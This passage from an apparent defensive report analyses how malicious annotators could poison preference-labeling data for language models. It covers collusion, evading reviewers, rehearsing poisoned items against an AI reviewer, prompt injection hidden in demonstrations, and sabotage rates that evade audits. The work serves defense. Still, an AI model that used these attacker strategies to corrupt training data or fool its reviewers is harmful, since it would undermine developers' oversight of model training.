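captured items = fkN / ((k + 1) / 2) = 2fN × k / (k + 1)

In the running example, this rises from 2,000 at k = 1 toward 4,000 as k grows. Going from one label per item to three triples the number of labels the attackers supply but only doubles the number they need for each item.

Assuming that honest annotators always agree, the next table shows how many of the 1,000 annotators would have to be attackers to reach three leak rates that caused harm in the poisoning experiments.

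| Leak rate | One label per item | Three labels, attackers choose their items | Three labels, random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 42 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 60 |
| 5% | 50 | 34 | 136 |

Attackers who choose their comparisons can also pick the most damaging ones, as the researchers did in *SAFER*. Random assignment leaves to chance which comparisons they capture.

Random assignment does not stop attackers from comparing notes afterwards. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009), a study of volunteer computing, contrasts saboteurs who falsify results at random with colluders who contact each other about each piece of work and return a false result only when they know they hold the majority. In the running example, such colluders would still capture only 113 comparisons, but each would falsify only about 11 of their 300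 labels and would never be outvoted on a false one.

When colluders outvote an honest annotator, the honest vote is the only evidence of their collusion. Silaghi and colleagues therefore collect all three results for every piece of work, even when the first two match, and postpone decisions until they can study each worker's votes together. A developer who saves money by requesting a third label only when the first two differ would lose this evidence on about 38 of the 113 captured comparisons, because the first two labels would both come from attackers and no honest annotator would see the item.

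### Drawing lots without losing expertise

Random assignment doesn't lower quality when every annotator can judge every item. When items need special knowledge, it would send medical questions to people who know no medicine. Academic conferences face the same problem when they assign papers to reviewers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and the conference combines the bids with other evidence, such as each reviewer's past publications, into a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper. Software then finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. A dishonest reviewer can exploit this by bidding for one paper and against all the others.

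Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, let the conference set an upper limit, Q, on the chance that a given reviewer gets a given paper, whatever the reviewer bids. Their method begins with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. Let S(r, p) be the similarity of reviewer r and paper p, and let F(r, p) be the chance that r gets p. The program chooses the values of F to

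maximize the sum of S(r, p) × F(r, p) over all pairs

subject to these conditions:

- F(r, p) lies between 0 and Q(r, p) for every pair.
- For each paper, the chances add up to exactly the number of reviews it needs.
- For each reviewer, the chances add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take.

The solution is a table of chances, and the conference still has to draw an assignment from it. Drawing each pair separately would leave some papers with too few reviewers and others with too many, so the algorithm looks for a closed loop of undecided pairs. Suppose reviewers A and B each have a 50% chance of getting paper 1 and a 50% chance of getting paper 2. Giving paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B keeps every total correct, and so does the reverse, so the algorithm flips a coin. In longer loops, it alternately raises and lowers the chances around the loop until at least one pair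 reaches 0 or 1. It weights the coin so that each pair's overall chance stays at its value in the table, and repeats until it has settled every pair.

The team tested this on data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. When they capped the probability of assigning any reviewer to any paper at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity and took 41 seconds to compute. They also simulated one malicious reviewer bidding for a target paper. Reviewers who were already a close match for the paper always got it under the standard method, but no more than half the time under the capped method. Similarity only estimates how well a reviewer's knowledge fits a paper, so a 9% loss of similarity does not mean the reviews are 9% worse.

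For labeling, the equivalent is a cap on the chance that any one annotator receives a given item. In the running example, where anyone can judge anything, a uniform draw at k = 3 gives each annotator a 0.3% chance of receiving each item, so no program is needed. The program becomes useful when skills differ, but the number of qualified people then limits how low the cap can go. If an item needs three labels and no annotator may have more than a 5% chance of receiving it, at least 60 people must be qualified to label it.

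### Keeping connected people off the same item

Capping each reviewer's chance of receiving an item does not directly limit the chance that two attackers both receive it. Two attackers who each have a 50% chance of receiving an item would capture it a quarter of the time at k = 3, if their draws were independent. Jecmen and colleagues raise this problem, noting that one honest reviewer can't outvote two dishonest ones. They would like conferences to be able to set a separate limit for each pair of reviewers on each paper. But they prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

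A narrower version of the problem can be solved, in which the conference divides the reviewers into groups, such as one per university, and forbids two members of a group from reviewing the same paper. The linear program then also requires that, for each paper, the assignment chances of a group's members add up to no more than 1. The sampling step rounds each group's total on each paper up or down to a whole number, so a total of 1 or less never becomes two reviewers.

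On the ICLR data with the 50% cap, keeping reviewers from the same group of 15 off the same paper did not reduce similarity any further. Even with only three large groups, which forces every paper to have one reviewer from each, the assignment kept 99.1% of the similarity possible with the cap alone. The dataset had no information about who worked where, so the researchers formed the groups at random. Real colleagues often share a specialty, so separating them could reduce similarity more.

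A developer can apply the same rule to annotators who share a work site, a vendor or a referral chain, in which one worker recruits the next. How much it helps depends on how the attackers are spread across these groups. Suppose the 1,000 annotators work for ten vendors, 100 at each, and the platform draws three different vendors for every item and then one annotator from each. If all 20 attackers work for the same vendor, they capture nothing. If they are split evenly between two vendors, they capture about 67 comparisons. If every vendor employs two of them, they capture about 118, so the rule does not help.

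Real connections also overlap. An annotator may share a site with one colleague and a referral chain with another, but the solvable case requires each person to belong to exactly one group. The developer can merge overlapping groups, which makes them larger, or discourage certain pairs instead of banning them. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. On a synthetic conference of 20,000 papers, the standard method put 163 pairs of past co-authors on the same paper. Capping individual assignment chances at 90% did no better, with 172 pairs. The paper's own method subtracts a penalty when co-authors are assigned to the same paper, and its sampling step tries to raise one co-author's chance while lowering the other's. It left 21 pairs and reduced match quality by 2.6%. With the same penalties but ordinary sampling,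 there were 199 pairs, so the sampling step accounted for much of the improvement.

All these rules require the developer to know who is connected. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes reviewers who recruit strangers in public chat groups to bid on each other's papers and return high scores. Conflict-of-interest checks miss these reviewers because they have no shared history. In a simulated conference, the strongest strategy used rings of reviewers who hid their deals among genuine bids and manipulated the text matching. They got the papers they wanted 67% of the time. Randomized assignment cut this to 31% and kept 96.8% of match quality. Forbidding pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers hardly changed the success rate, because the rings had more than two members.

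Xing and Brian also argue that randomness makes it harder for colluders to police each other, because a partner who fails to get a paper may have been unlucky or may never have bid on it. In their model without randomization, colluders can give up on a partner after three to five missed rounds. With randomization, they would have to tolerate at least seven to avoid dropping too many faithful partners, but tolerating more than five lets a partner stop cooperating and still profit. These figures depend on the paper's assumed penalties and payoffs. The argument is weaker for annotators who share a goal, since they have less need to police each other than reviewers who trade favors. It applies better to someone who bribes annotators to falsify particular items, since an annotator who takes the money can plausibly claim never to have received those items.

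### Attackers who choose whom to corrupt after the draw

The running example assumes that the attackers are already in place before the platform assigns any work. Someone who bribes annotators or breaks into their computers can instead wait to see who gets which tasks before choosing whom to target. *Adversarial Task Allocation* (Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2017) models an attacker who picks one worker after the assignment and destroys the value of everything that worker does. The defender knows each worker's accuracy and wants as many correct answers as possible.

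If the attacker knows the defender's policy but not whom it will select, one of the best policies is a lottery that gives all the work to a single worker. Suppose there are 100 tasks and two workers, with accuracies of 90% and 60%. The lottery picks the better worker 40% of the time and the other 60% of the time. Whichever worker the attacker targets, the defender can expect 36 correct answers. A fixed split, with 40 tasks for the better worker and 60 for the other, also leaves 36, and it still does if the attacker sees the assignment. The lottery leaves nothing if the attacker learns its result. In simulations with up to 20 workers, the best lottery beat the best fixed split by less than 3%, and Hajaj and Vorobeychik recommend the fixed split when the defender is unsure what the attacker can see.

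This apparent case against random assignment comes from a model that treats a false label as no worse than a missing one, so each task gets one worker and there is no vote. When labels go to a vote, hiding the assignment is valuable. At k = 3, an outsider who can read the assignment table needs to bribe only two people to capture a chosen comparison, while one who cannot read it would have to control half the workforce, 500 people, for an even chance. The platform should therefore hide from annotators who else is labeling an item, and restrict which of its staff can look this up.

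*Adversarial Task Assignment* (Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2018) models an attacker who sees the assignment and attacks several workers. Planned assignment did better than purely random assignment, and the gap widened as the attacker targeted more workers. This result supports spreading the work evenly, because purely random assignment gives some workers much more work than others, which makes them better targets. A platform can avoid this by giving everyone the same number of items and randomizing only which items each worker gets.

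### What random assignment does not stop

Attackers who follow a shared rule do not need to contact each other while labeling. *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems* (Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes saboteurs who contact each other directly from those who fetch a false answer from a common server. It adds that false answers to multiple-choice questions can match by accident. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so any two attackers who falsify the same comparison will match. Suppose the twenty attackers agree in advance to falsify everything on one topic, which covers a quarter of the comparisons. They would capture about 28 comparisons, all on that topic, against 7 if each falsified a random quarter of their work. Even attackers who never share an item can tip split votes between honest annotators, and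 random assignment does not prevent this.

Watanabe and colleagues found in simulation that a platform could withstand even constant collusion by 35% of its workers if it weighted votes by each worker's record and expelled anyone who was outvoted. This works because the workers are computers, and honest computers return the same answer. A labeling platform whose honest annotators are 75% accurate would soon expel everyone under the same rule.

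Annotators who write their own prompts effectively assign work to themselves. Suppose each annotator writes 100 prompts and votes on the answers, and the platform picks two more voters at random for each prompt. The attackers' 2,000 prompts each start with one hostile vote, and they capture about 75 of them. If annotators can't vote on their own prompts and the platform picks all three voters at random, the number falls to about 2. This change requires one more label per prompt but no expertise. However, attackers can still write prompts that divide honest voters. A developer can prevent this by supplying all the prompts, but loses the variety and specialist questions that annotators contribute.

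The more items annotators can skip, the weaker random assignment becomes. If attackers can skip one item for every item they accept, they can concentrate on half the dataset, where they supply 4% of the labels instead of 2%. They then capture about 234 comparisons, twice as many as before. If they can skip nine for every one they accept, they can concentrate on a tenth of the dataset and capture about 1,040. With no limit, they can nearly choose their own work. Letting a task expire has the same effect as skipping it, so the platform has to count both toward the limit.

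A strict limit on skips would close most of this gap, but honest annotators also skip questions they cannot answer. Forcing them to guess makes them less accurate, which gives attackers more split votes to decide. A better approach is to assign annotators items only in areas where they have passed a test, so that honest annotators have less reason to skip, and to look closely at anyone who still skips often.

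However, tests of this kind create small pools, and random assignment within a small pool offers little protection. Suppose only ten annotators can judge 1,000 of the items, and two of them are attackers. With three labels per item, both attackers will be assigned to about 67 of these items (6.7%) and can outvote the third annotator, compared with about one item if the whole workforce could label them. With five labels per item, two attackers can never form a majority, but three attackers in the pool would form one on 8.3% of the items.

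The platform can enlarge the pool by admitting people with less expertise. Adding 30 honest annotators to the ten would reduce the two attackers' share at k = 3 to about 0.4%, but most labels would then come from the less qualified people. Hajaj and Vorobeychik (2018) estimate the loss from a similar tradeoff when no attack takes place. Compared with using the most accurate workers, spreading 100 tasks widely enough to withstand the loss of one worker reduced the expected value by 24.9% with five workers and 4.6% with fifty. This defense therefore loses the most value in the areas where experts are scarcest, and in some of those areas the developer may have no additional experts to hire.

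One person may also hold many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The malicious share, f, is the share of accounts, not people, so the 20 attackers in the running example could be one person with 20 logins, who could raise f by opening more. Checking identity documents and grouping accounts that share a device or a bank account make this harder, and the developer loses almost no expertise because these measures affect few honest workers. They do not help against someone who rents accounts from real people. When a vendor manages the accounts, the developer may not know who is behind any of them, and the safest course is to treat the whole vendor as one group.

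## Senior reviewers: what they see and what they miss

A majority vote cannot decide whether a written answer is safe to train on, and random assignment gives little protection in a specialty that only ten annotators understand. In both cases a developer can add a reviewer tier, in which more trusted workers approve, correct or reject the work of those below them. How much this helps depends on the detection rate, d, the chance that someone checking a poisoned item recognizes it as bad. Most of the evidence on d comes from other kinds of work, and much of it is discouraging. In a large trial in medical publishing, reviewers found on average a third or less of the serious errors researchers had planted.

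### Which items reach the reviewer

Under full review, the reviewer reads every item. Under arbitration, two annotators label each item independently, and a senior reviewer, called an arbitrator, sees only the items they disagree on. Under escalation, the reviewer sees only the items that annotators flag, for example because the guidelines don't cover them.

Full review has the simplest arithmetic. Attackers falsify a fraction f × s of the items, and reviewers miss a fraction 1 − d of those:

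leak rate = f × s × (1 − d)

In the running example, 20 attackers who falsify everything produce 2,000 poisoned items. If d is 0.5, reviewers catch half of them and accept the other 1,000, a leak rate of 1%. d would have to exceed 0.85 to bring the leak rate below 0.3%, the smallest dose that did harm in the poisoning experiments.

Escalation alone leaves all 2,000 false labels in place, because attackers have no reason to flag their own. It helps only when several people handle the same work, as when an honest annotator ranks an answer that an attacker wrote and notices something odd. Even then, somebody has to respond to the flag. In 2026 a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab told Bianet, a Turkish news outlet, that team leads rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changed guidelines. Some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles.

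Arbitration needs two labels for each comparison, so each annotator in the running example now supplies 200 labels. The arbitrator never sees the roughly 38 comparisons where both labels come from attackers. Another 3,924 comparisons have one label from an attacker and one from an honest annotator. If honest annotators never made mistakes, all of these would reach the arbitrator, and every case in the queue would involve an attacker.

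Honest mistakes let some false labels through and send the arbitrator many disagreements that no attacker caused. Suppose honest accuracy, p, is 0.84. On about 628 of the 3,924 comparisons, the honest annotator makes the mistake the attacker wants, so the two agree and the false label goes through. Honest annotators also disagree with each other on 2p(1 − p) of their comparisons, or about 27%, which would be nearly 27,000 cases if the whole workforce were honest. With the attackers included, the arbitrator receives about 29,100 cases, and an attacker caused the disagreement in only 3,300 of them.

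The table shows how many poisoned items the developer accepts under each design. "Skill" is the detection rate under full review and, under arbitration, the chance that the reviewer chooses the right label.

| Design | Comparisons the senior person reads | Accepted at 50% skill | Accepted at 84% skill | Accepted at 95% skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | only those that annotators flag | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
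| Arbitration | about 29,100 | 2,310 | 1,190 | 830 |
| Full review | 100,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 100 |

An arbitrator who guesses, picking the right label half the time, does worse than a single unchecked label, because collecting two labels lets attackers label almost twice as many comparisons. One who is right 84% of the time is no better than an ordinary annotator and amounts to a third vote. Even a perfect arbitrator would leave about 670 poisoned items, because those never reach arbitration.

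### Arbitration and peer review in real projects

FamilySearch, which puts genealogical records online, has used arbitration on a very large scale. FamilySearch's *The Key to Unlocking Their Stories* (2013) explains that two volunteers copied the details from every historical image, and when their versions matched, the record went straight to publication. In most batches the versions differed somewhere, and an arbitrator chose between them. Arbitrators had usually completed at least 200 batches or 2,000 names with high accuracy, which a patient attacker could also do.

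This design suits copying better than preference comparisons. Ben Brumfield described classifying a thousand errors that volunteers made when copying death certificates for the Missouri State Archives, in a webinar transcribed in *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription* (Bastida, 2022). One person read "bland" as "blood", and another typed a whole name with the right hand one key out of place. Two people seldom make the same mistake of this kind, so a match is good evidence that both are right. On a preference comparison, two annotators who are both wrong always match. At p = 0.84, this happens on 2.6% of honest pairs.

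The Missouri archive also uses a longer chain, described by FromThePage, the transcription platform Brumfield created. When two volunteers differ, a third transcribes the record, and staff step in only if all three versions differ. A comparison with two possible answers can't produce three different labels, so if a developer borrowed this rule, senior reviewers would never see an item.

*Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) compared FamilySearch's arbitration with peer review, in which a second volunteer checks the first one's finished work. Peer review took much less time but was less accurate for some fields, probably because the reviewer sees an answer before forming one, and it is easy to accept a plausible answer. People who label text while seeing a model's suggestion are also drawn toward that suggestion. For preference comparisons, the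 developer can avoid this by having reviewers choose an answer before they see the annotator's label. This doesn't work for demonstrations, because the reviewer has to read the annotator's text to judge it.

Commercial projects use peer review for difficult material too. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a 2025 essay by circe, describes how a friend wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The friend posed a question with a single final answer, a model tried to solve it, and the friend marked the first faulty line of its reasoning and wrote a corrected step. The model continued from there, usually needing up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every prompt and its answer.

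These reviewers are the same people who write the problems, so the platform has no separate group whose honesty it has more reason to trust. A reviewer who checks only the final answer could also approve a correct result reached by a false argument, which matters because the model learns from the corrected steps as well as the answer.

### Experiments with planted errors

Measuring d requires knowing where all the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Schroter and colleagues did this with reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, by inserting nine major and five minor errors into three papers reporting randomized trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers took part and that the researchers had removed the authors' names. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper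 and found, on average, 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, which puts d for a single major error between 29% and 33%.

In the running example, a detection rate of 30% would leave 1,400 of the 2,000 poisoned items. The comparison is rough, since a research paper is much longer than a pair of chatbot answers. But each of these papers contained many serious errors, while a poisoned demonstration may contain just one, and 98% of the items in a reviewer's queue would contain none. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may well become less watchful.

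Some reviewers must have been considerably better than others at finding errors. If every reviewer had the same chance of finding each error, the standard deviation of their counts would be at most about 1.4, but for the paper with the lowest average it was 1.9. In the planted-error studies that *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* summarizes, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

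Credentials are a poor guide to which reviewers are better. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* cites earlier research in which academic rank, research training and grant funding did not predict the quality of reviews. If the same holds for annotation, promoting people with doctorates to the reviewer tier may raise d very little.

Training has not helped much either. In the same paper, a self-teaching package made reviewers marginally better at finding errors, but the improvement disappeared within six months. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent nearly two hours on each manuscript, so haste alone does not explain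 what they missed.

Asking narrower questions looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial took a short online course, then used a structured tool to check nine features of a report. They judged 6.4 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual review, though these figures are not detection rates because they include features that were adequately reported. A developer could ask reviewers whether a prompt contains an out-of-place phrase, or whether the preferred answer helps with something harmful, instead of asking whether the item looks good.

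The experiment closest to sabotage of training data comes from OpenAI. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the code. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model the team had trained to criticize code. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult to find.

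The researchers also compared the inserted bugs with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had noticed in ordinary work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. Part of this difference arises because a person had already spotted every natural bug in the comparison. Estimating d from the mistakes that reviewers report in their everyday work is still risky, because those reports include only the mistakes they are able to see.

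### Errors that experts approved

FrontierMath, a well-known test for AI models, shows how many honest errors can survive expert review. It is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization, which describes them as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians". In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. In June, after human checks, Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

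Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, organized by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe several layers of checking in the paper of the same name. The organizers first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on the remaining questions, then organizers and experts decided which to approve. After release, the public could report mistakes.

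FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, used its literature-search agent and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025). The exam's organizers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%. Ríos attributes the problem partly to an instruction that reviewers spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind an answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the process did not require a full accuracy check.

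The rule that the models must answer a question incorrectly probably contributed as well. Suppose 3% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes most of the sound questions but keeps nearly all the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions would then make up about 24% of those that reach the reviewers. The mathematics project that circe describes has a similar rule, under which contributors earn nothing if the model solves their problem quickly. Submitting a false answer is an easy way to meet that condition, and it would help a cheat and a saboteur equally.

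Reviewers also approved many faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, but none of these cases gives a value for d, because the cases show only how many errors reviewers missed and d also depends on how many they caught. For example, Epoch corrected or removed 147 problems. Its original reviewers caught half of all the errors if they had already weeded out another 147 faulty problems, but only about a tenth if they had weeded out 16.

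Deliberate errors may also be easier or harder to catch than honest ones, depending on the attack. An attacker who wants a model to obey any harmful request containing a secret phrase has to mark openly harmful answers as better, which a reviewer looking for harm should notice. An attacker who promotes one product or opinion leaves labels that resemble ordinary taste, and reviewers may not be able to tell the difference even with more time or expertise. So the benchmarks show that several rounds of expert review can leave a large share of items wrong, but they don't measure how well the same reviewers would catch sabotage.

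### Reviewers with too much to read

If each check took the 50 minutes that OpenAI's contractors spent on code, reviewing all 100,000 items in the running example would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full time for a year. Comparing two short answers takes less time than reviewing code, but even five minutes per item would add up to over 8,000 hours, so a developer has an incentive to hurry reviewers or skip items.

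If a team skips half the items for lack of time, and d is 0.5 on those it reads, the overall detection rate is 0.25 and 1,500 poisoned items get through. Hurrying may do equal damage and be harder to notice, because every item still shows an approval. The mathematics platform in circe's account paid $25 an hour for reviewing and $50 for writing, which gives skilled people little reason to review thoroughly. Delays can also result. In 2013 FamilySearch was behind by nearly four million images because it could not publish disputed records until an arbitrator had settled them.

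The best-known account of an overwhelmed reviewer tier concerns Scale AI. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays a 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. A program to train Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024 was supposed to use experts, but contributors reportedly submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text. A former manager responsible for reviewing and approving work told Inc. that the company had "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team, which had too few people to track them down. Some of those who lost their accounts came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

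A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. It is unclear from the reports how much bad work reached Google, and the people described in them wanted money, not influence over a model. But gibberish is much easier to recognize than a carefully falsified label. If reviewers could not keep up with gibberish, they would have had little time to look for anything subtle, and an attacker in the same project would have been less conspicuous than hundreds of other people.

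Attackers can also learn what reviewers look for from poorly secured project documents. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 of Scale AI's project documents open to anyone with the link. They included confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files.

### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read every item at a small fraction of the cost of a person, so a developer might use one to choose which items people check. McAleese and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. CriticGPT looked for problems, and where it reported one, a person reviewed the answer alongside the model's criticism. In 24% of those cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the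 rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

The comparison favors the model somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers to which it had objected. Still, it shows that reviewers find more problems in the same number of readings when a model points them to suspicious items. In the other 76% of cases, however, the reviewers did not find a problem that serious. When CriticGPT made more claims about a piece of code, it caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. In the running example, a model that objected to 5% of the honest items would raise 4,900 false alarms. If it also caught half the poisoned items, about one in six of its objections would be right.

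How much it helps to use both human reviewers and a model depends on whether they miss the same items. Suppose people catch 30% of poisoned items and a model catches 60%. If their misses are independent, 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, of the poisoned items escape both, which is 560 in the running example. If the model catches everything that people would, the human reviewers add nothing and 40% escape, or 800.

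OpenAI's evidence on the "flawless" answers and Epoch's review of FrontierMath both suggest that the model noticed things people had missed. In OpenAI's code experiments, however, teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, although they reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors in these teams started with the model's comments on the screen and deleted comments more often than they added their own, so they mainly filtered the model's findings. A developer who wants two separate chances to catch an item should have people review it before they see what the model found.

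Two models can also miss different things. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called a discriminator to estimate whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. On the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critic models still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminator and the critics were related GPT-4-type models trained for different tasks, so this result only hints that combining models could help.

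Model reviewers were less useful for a task that resembles a difficult preference comparison. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and the model's criticism did not significantly help them. Current models would presumably do better than this early GPT-4-sized critic, but a model still cannot reliably expose an error it does not understand.

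Models can also make the same mistakes as annotators. If annotators secretly copy a chatbot's choices and the developer reviews their labels with the same chatbot, it will tend to approve its own errors. McAleese and colleagues caution that critic models could introduce consistent biases into the labels, which might do more harm in training than the scattered human errors they remove.

A deliberate attacker can also rehearse against a model reviewer. OpenAI's contractors had access to a critic model while inserting bugs and were asked to check that it missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this check strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find. An attacker who can use the reviewing model, or one much like it, can revise a poisoned answer until it passes. They can also hide instructions to the reviewer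 in the text of a demonstration, a technique called prompt injection. A developer can make rehearsal harder by using a reviewing model that annotators cannot access and by withholding detailed reasons for rejections.

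## Auditing a sample of each worker's output

Reviewing every item can take thousands of hours, but a developer can learn a good deal about an annotator from a small part of their work. In an audit, someone the developer trusts draws a random sample of the items an annotator has already submitted and checks each one. The audit rate, q, is the fraction of an annotator's items that auditors check. An audit is mainly meant to assess the annotator, while a senior reviewer decides whether to accept a single item. The developer can then use the audit's results to act on everything the annotator submitted, including items nobody checked.

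Developers can also test annotators with gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed, unlabeled, into ordinary work. Gold questions cost much less than audits because software can grade them immediately and developers can reuse them, while audits take a skilled person's time. But the developer has to choose gold questions before the annotator starts, and a malicious annotator who recognizes one can answer it honestly. Auditors choose their sample after the work is submitted, when an attacker can no longer change it.

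### The chance of catching an attacker

Suppose an attacker has submitted m poisoned items. An audit exposes a particular one only if the auditor draws it, which has probability q, and then recognizes it as bad, which has probability d. Each poisoned item therefore escapes with probability 1 − qd, and the attacker goes free only if all m of them escape:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − qd)^m

In the running example, each annotator labels 100 comparisons, so a 5% audit rate means about five checks per person and 5,000 in total. If auditors recognize every poisoned item they see, they have a 99% chance of catching an attacker who falsifies all 100 labels, but only a 40% chance of catching one who falsifies ten. That 40% falls to 22% if auditors recognize half of the poisoned items they see (d = 0.5), and to 14% if they recognize 30%, the rate medical reviewers achieved on planted errors.

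The relevant d is the one for the items the attacker chose to falsify, and it can be very low if those items are all close calls.

Audits remove little poison directly. If the twenty attackers falsify everything and the developer deletes only the bad items the auditors find, 1,900 of the 2,000 poisoned items remain. The benefit comes from how the developer handles the rest of a caught worker's output.

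### Spot-checking and the attacker's best sabotage rate

Sarmenta proposed a rule for volunteer computing that he called spot-checking. If a check finds even one bad result from a worker, the system discards everything the worker has submitted, has the work redone, and bars the worker from returning.

This rule gives an attacker a reason to poison fewer items. Each additional poisoned item adds to the damage if the attacker isn't caught, but it also makes getting caught more likely, and a caught attacker contributes nothing. The table shows the results for the running example at a 5% audit rate.

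| Items each attacker falsifies | Chance of catching the attacker, d = 1 | Chance of catching the attacker, d = 0.5 | Poisoned items accepted, d = 1 | Poisoned items accepted, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 77 | 88 |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 120 | 155 |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 143 | 241 |
| 40 | 87% | 64% | 103 | 291 |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 12 | 159 |

When checks are perfect, attackers do best by falsifying about 20 items each. Around 13 of the 20 attackers then lose all their work, and the other seven get about 143 poisoned items through in total. If the attackers falsify everything, they get only 12 through.

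The best rate follows from a short calculation. If each worker handles n items and an attacker falsifies a fraction s of them, the chance of escaping a perfect audit is about e^(−qns). The poison that gets through is proportional to s × e^(−qns), which is largest at s = 1/(qn), where it equals 1/(qne). Sarmenta's bound on the leak rate multiplies this by the number of attackers per honest worker:

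leak rate ≤ (1 / (qne)) × (f / (1 − f)), approximately

With q = 5%, n = 100 and f = 2%, the bound is 0.15%, or about 150 poisoned items. If checks are imperfect, the developer can replace q with qd, which raises the bound to 300 items at d = 0.5 and 500 at d = 0.3. At 500 items, the leak rate is 0.5%, the same share of chosen flips that lowered a reward model's safety score by nine points.

Sarmenta compares spot-checking with voting. Spot-checking slows a computation by a factor of 1/(1 − q), about 5% here, while voting at least doubles the work. He found that spot-checking performs better when the target error rate is fairly high, around 1%, and especially when more than about 5% of workers are saboteurs. Adding checks lowers the leak rate only in proportion to their number, much more slowly than adding votes does, so voting is better for reaching very low error rates. In the running example,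 three labels per comparison left 113 captured items and required 200,000 extra labels, provided honest annotators always agreed, while perfect spot-checking leaves up to 150 with 5,000 checks.

By the same calculation, each attacker can expect to get no more than about 1/(qde) poisoned items through, or 7.4 with perfect checks, however many items that person handles. A developer who audits can therefore benefit from having fewer annotators who each do more. If 100 people labeled 1,000 comparisons each, a malicious share of 2% would mean two attackers, and the bound on their combined total would fall to 15 items with the same 5,000 checks. This conflicts with the advice of Wu and colleagues to give many annotators a small share each. Small shares limit the harm one person can do when nobody is checking, but they also give auditors less evidence about each person.

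### False alarms and delayed discoveries

Sarmenta's rule would punish honest mistakes if it were applied to people. If auditors treated every label they disagreed with as sabotage, an annotator with 75% accuracy would pass five checks only 24% of the time.

Even a small false-alarm rate is a problem, because honest annotators far outnumber attackers. Suppose auditors mistake 1% of honest items for sabotage. If they check five items per annotator, about 48 of the 980 honest annotators would have their work discarded and lose their jobs, compared with 13 attackers.

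A developer can treat the first suspicious item as a reason to look further. If auditors checked 20 more items from each of these 61 people and required two more bad ones, they would still catch about 95% of the attackers who falsified a fifth of their work. They would also clear all but about one of the honest annotators, as long as false alarms occur at random. This takes around 1,200 additional checks. It helps less with honest annotators who repeatedly disagree with the auditor because their tastes are unusual.

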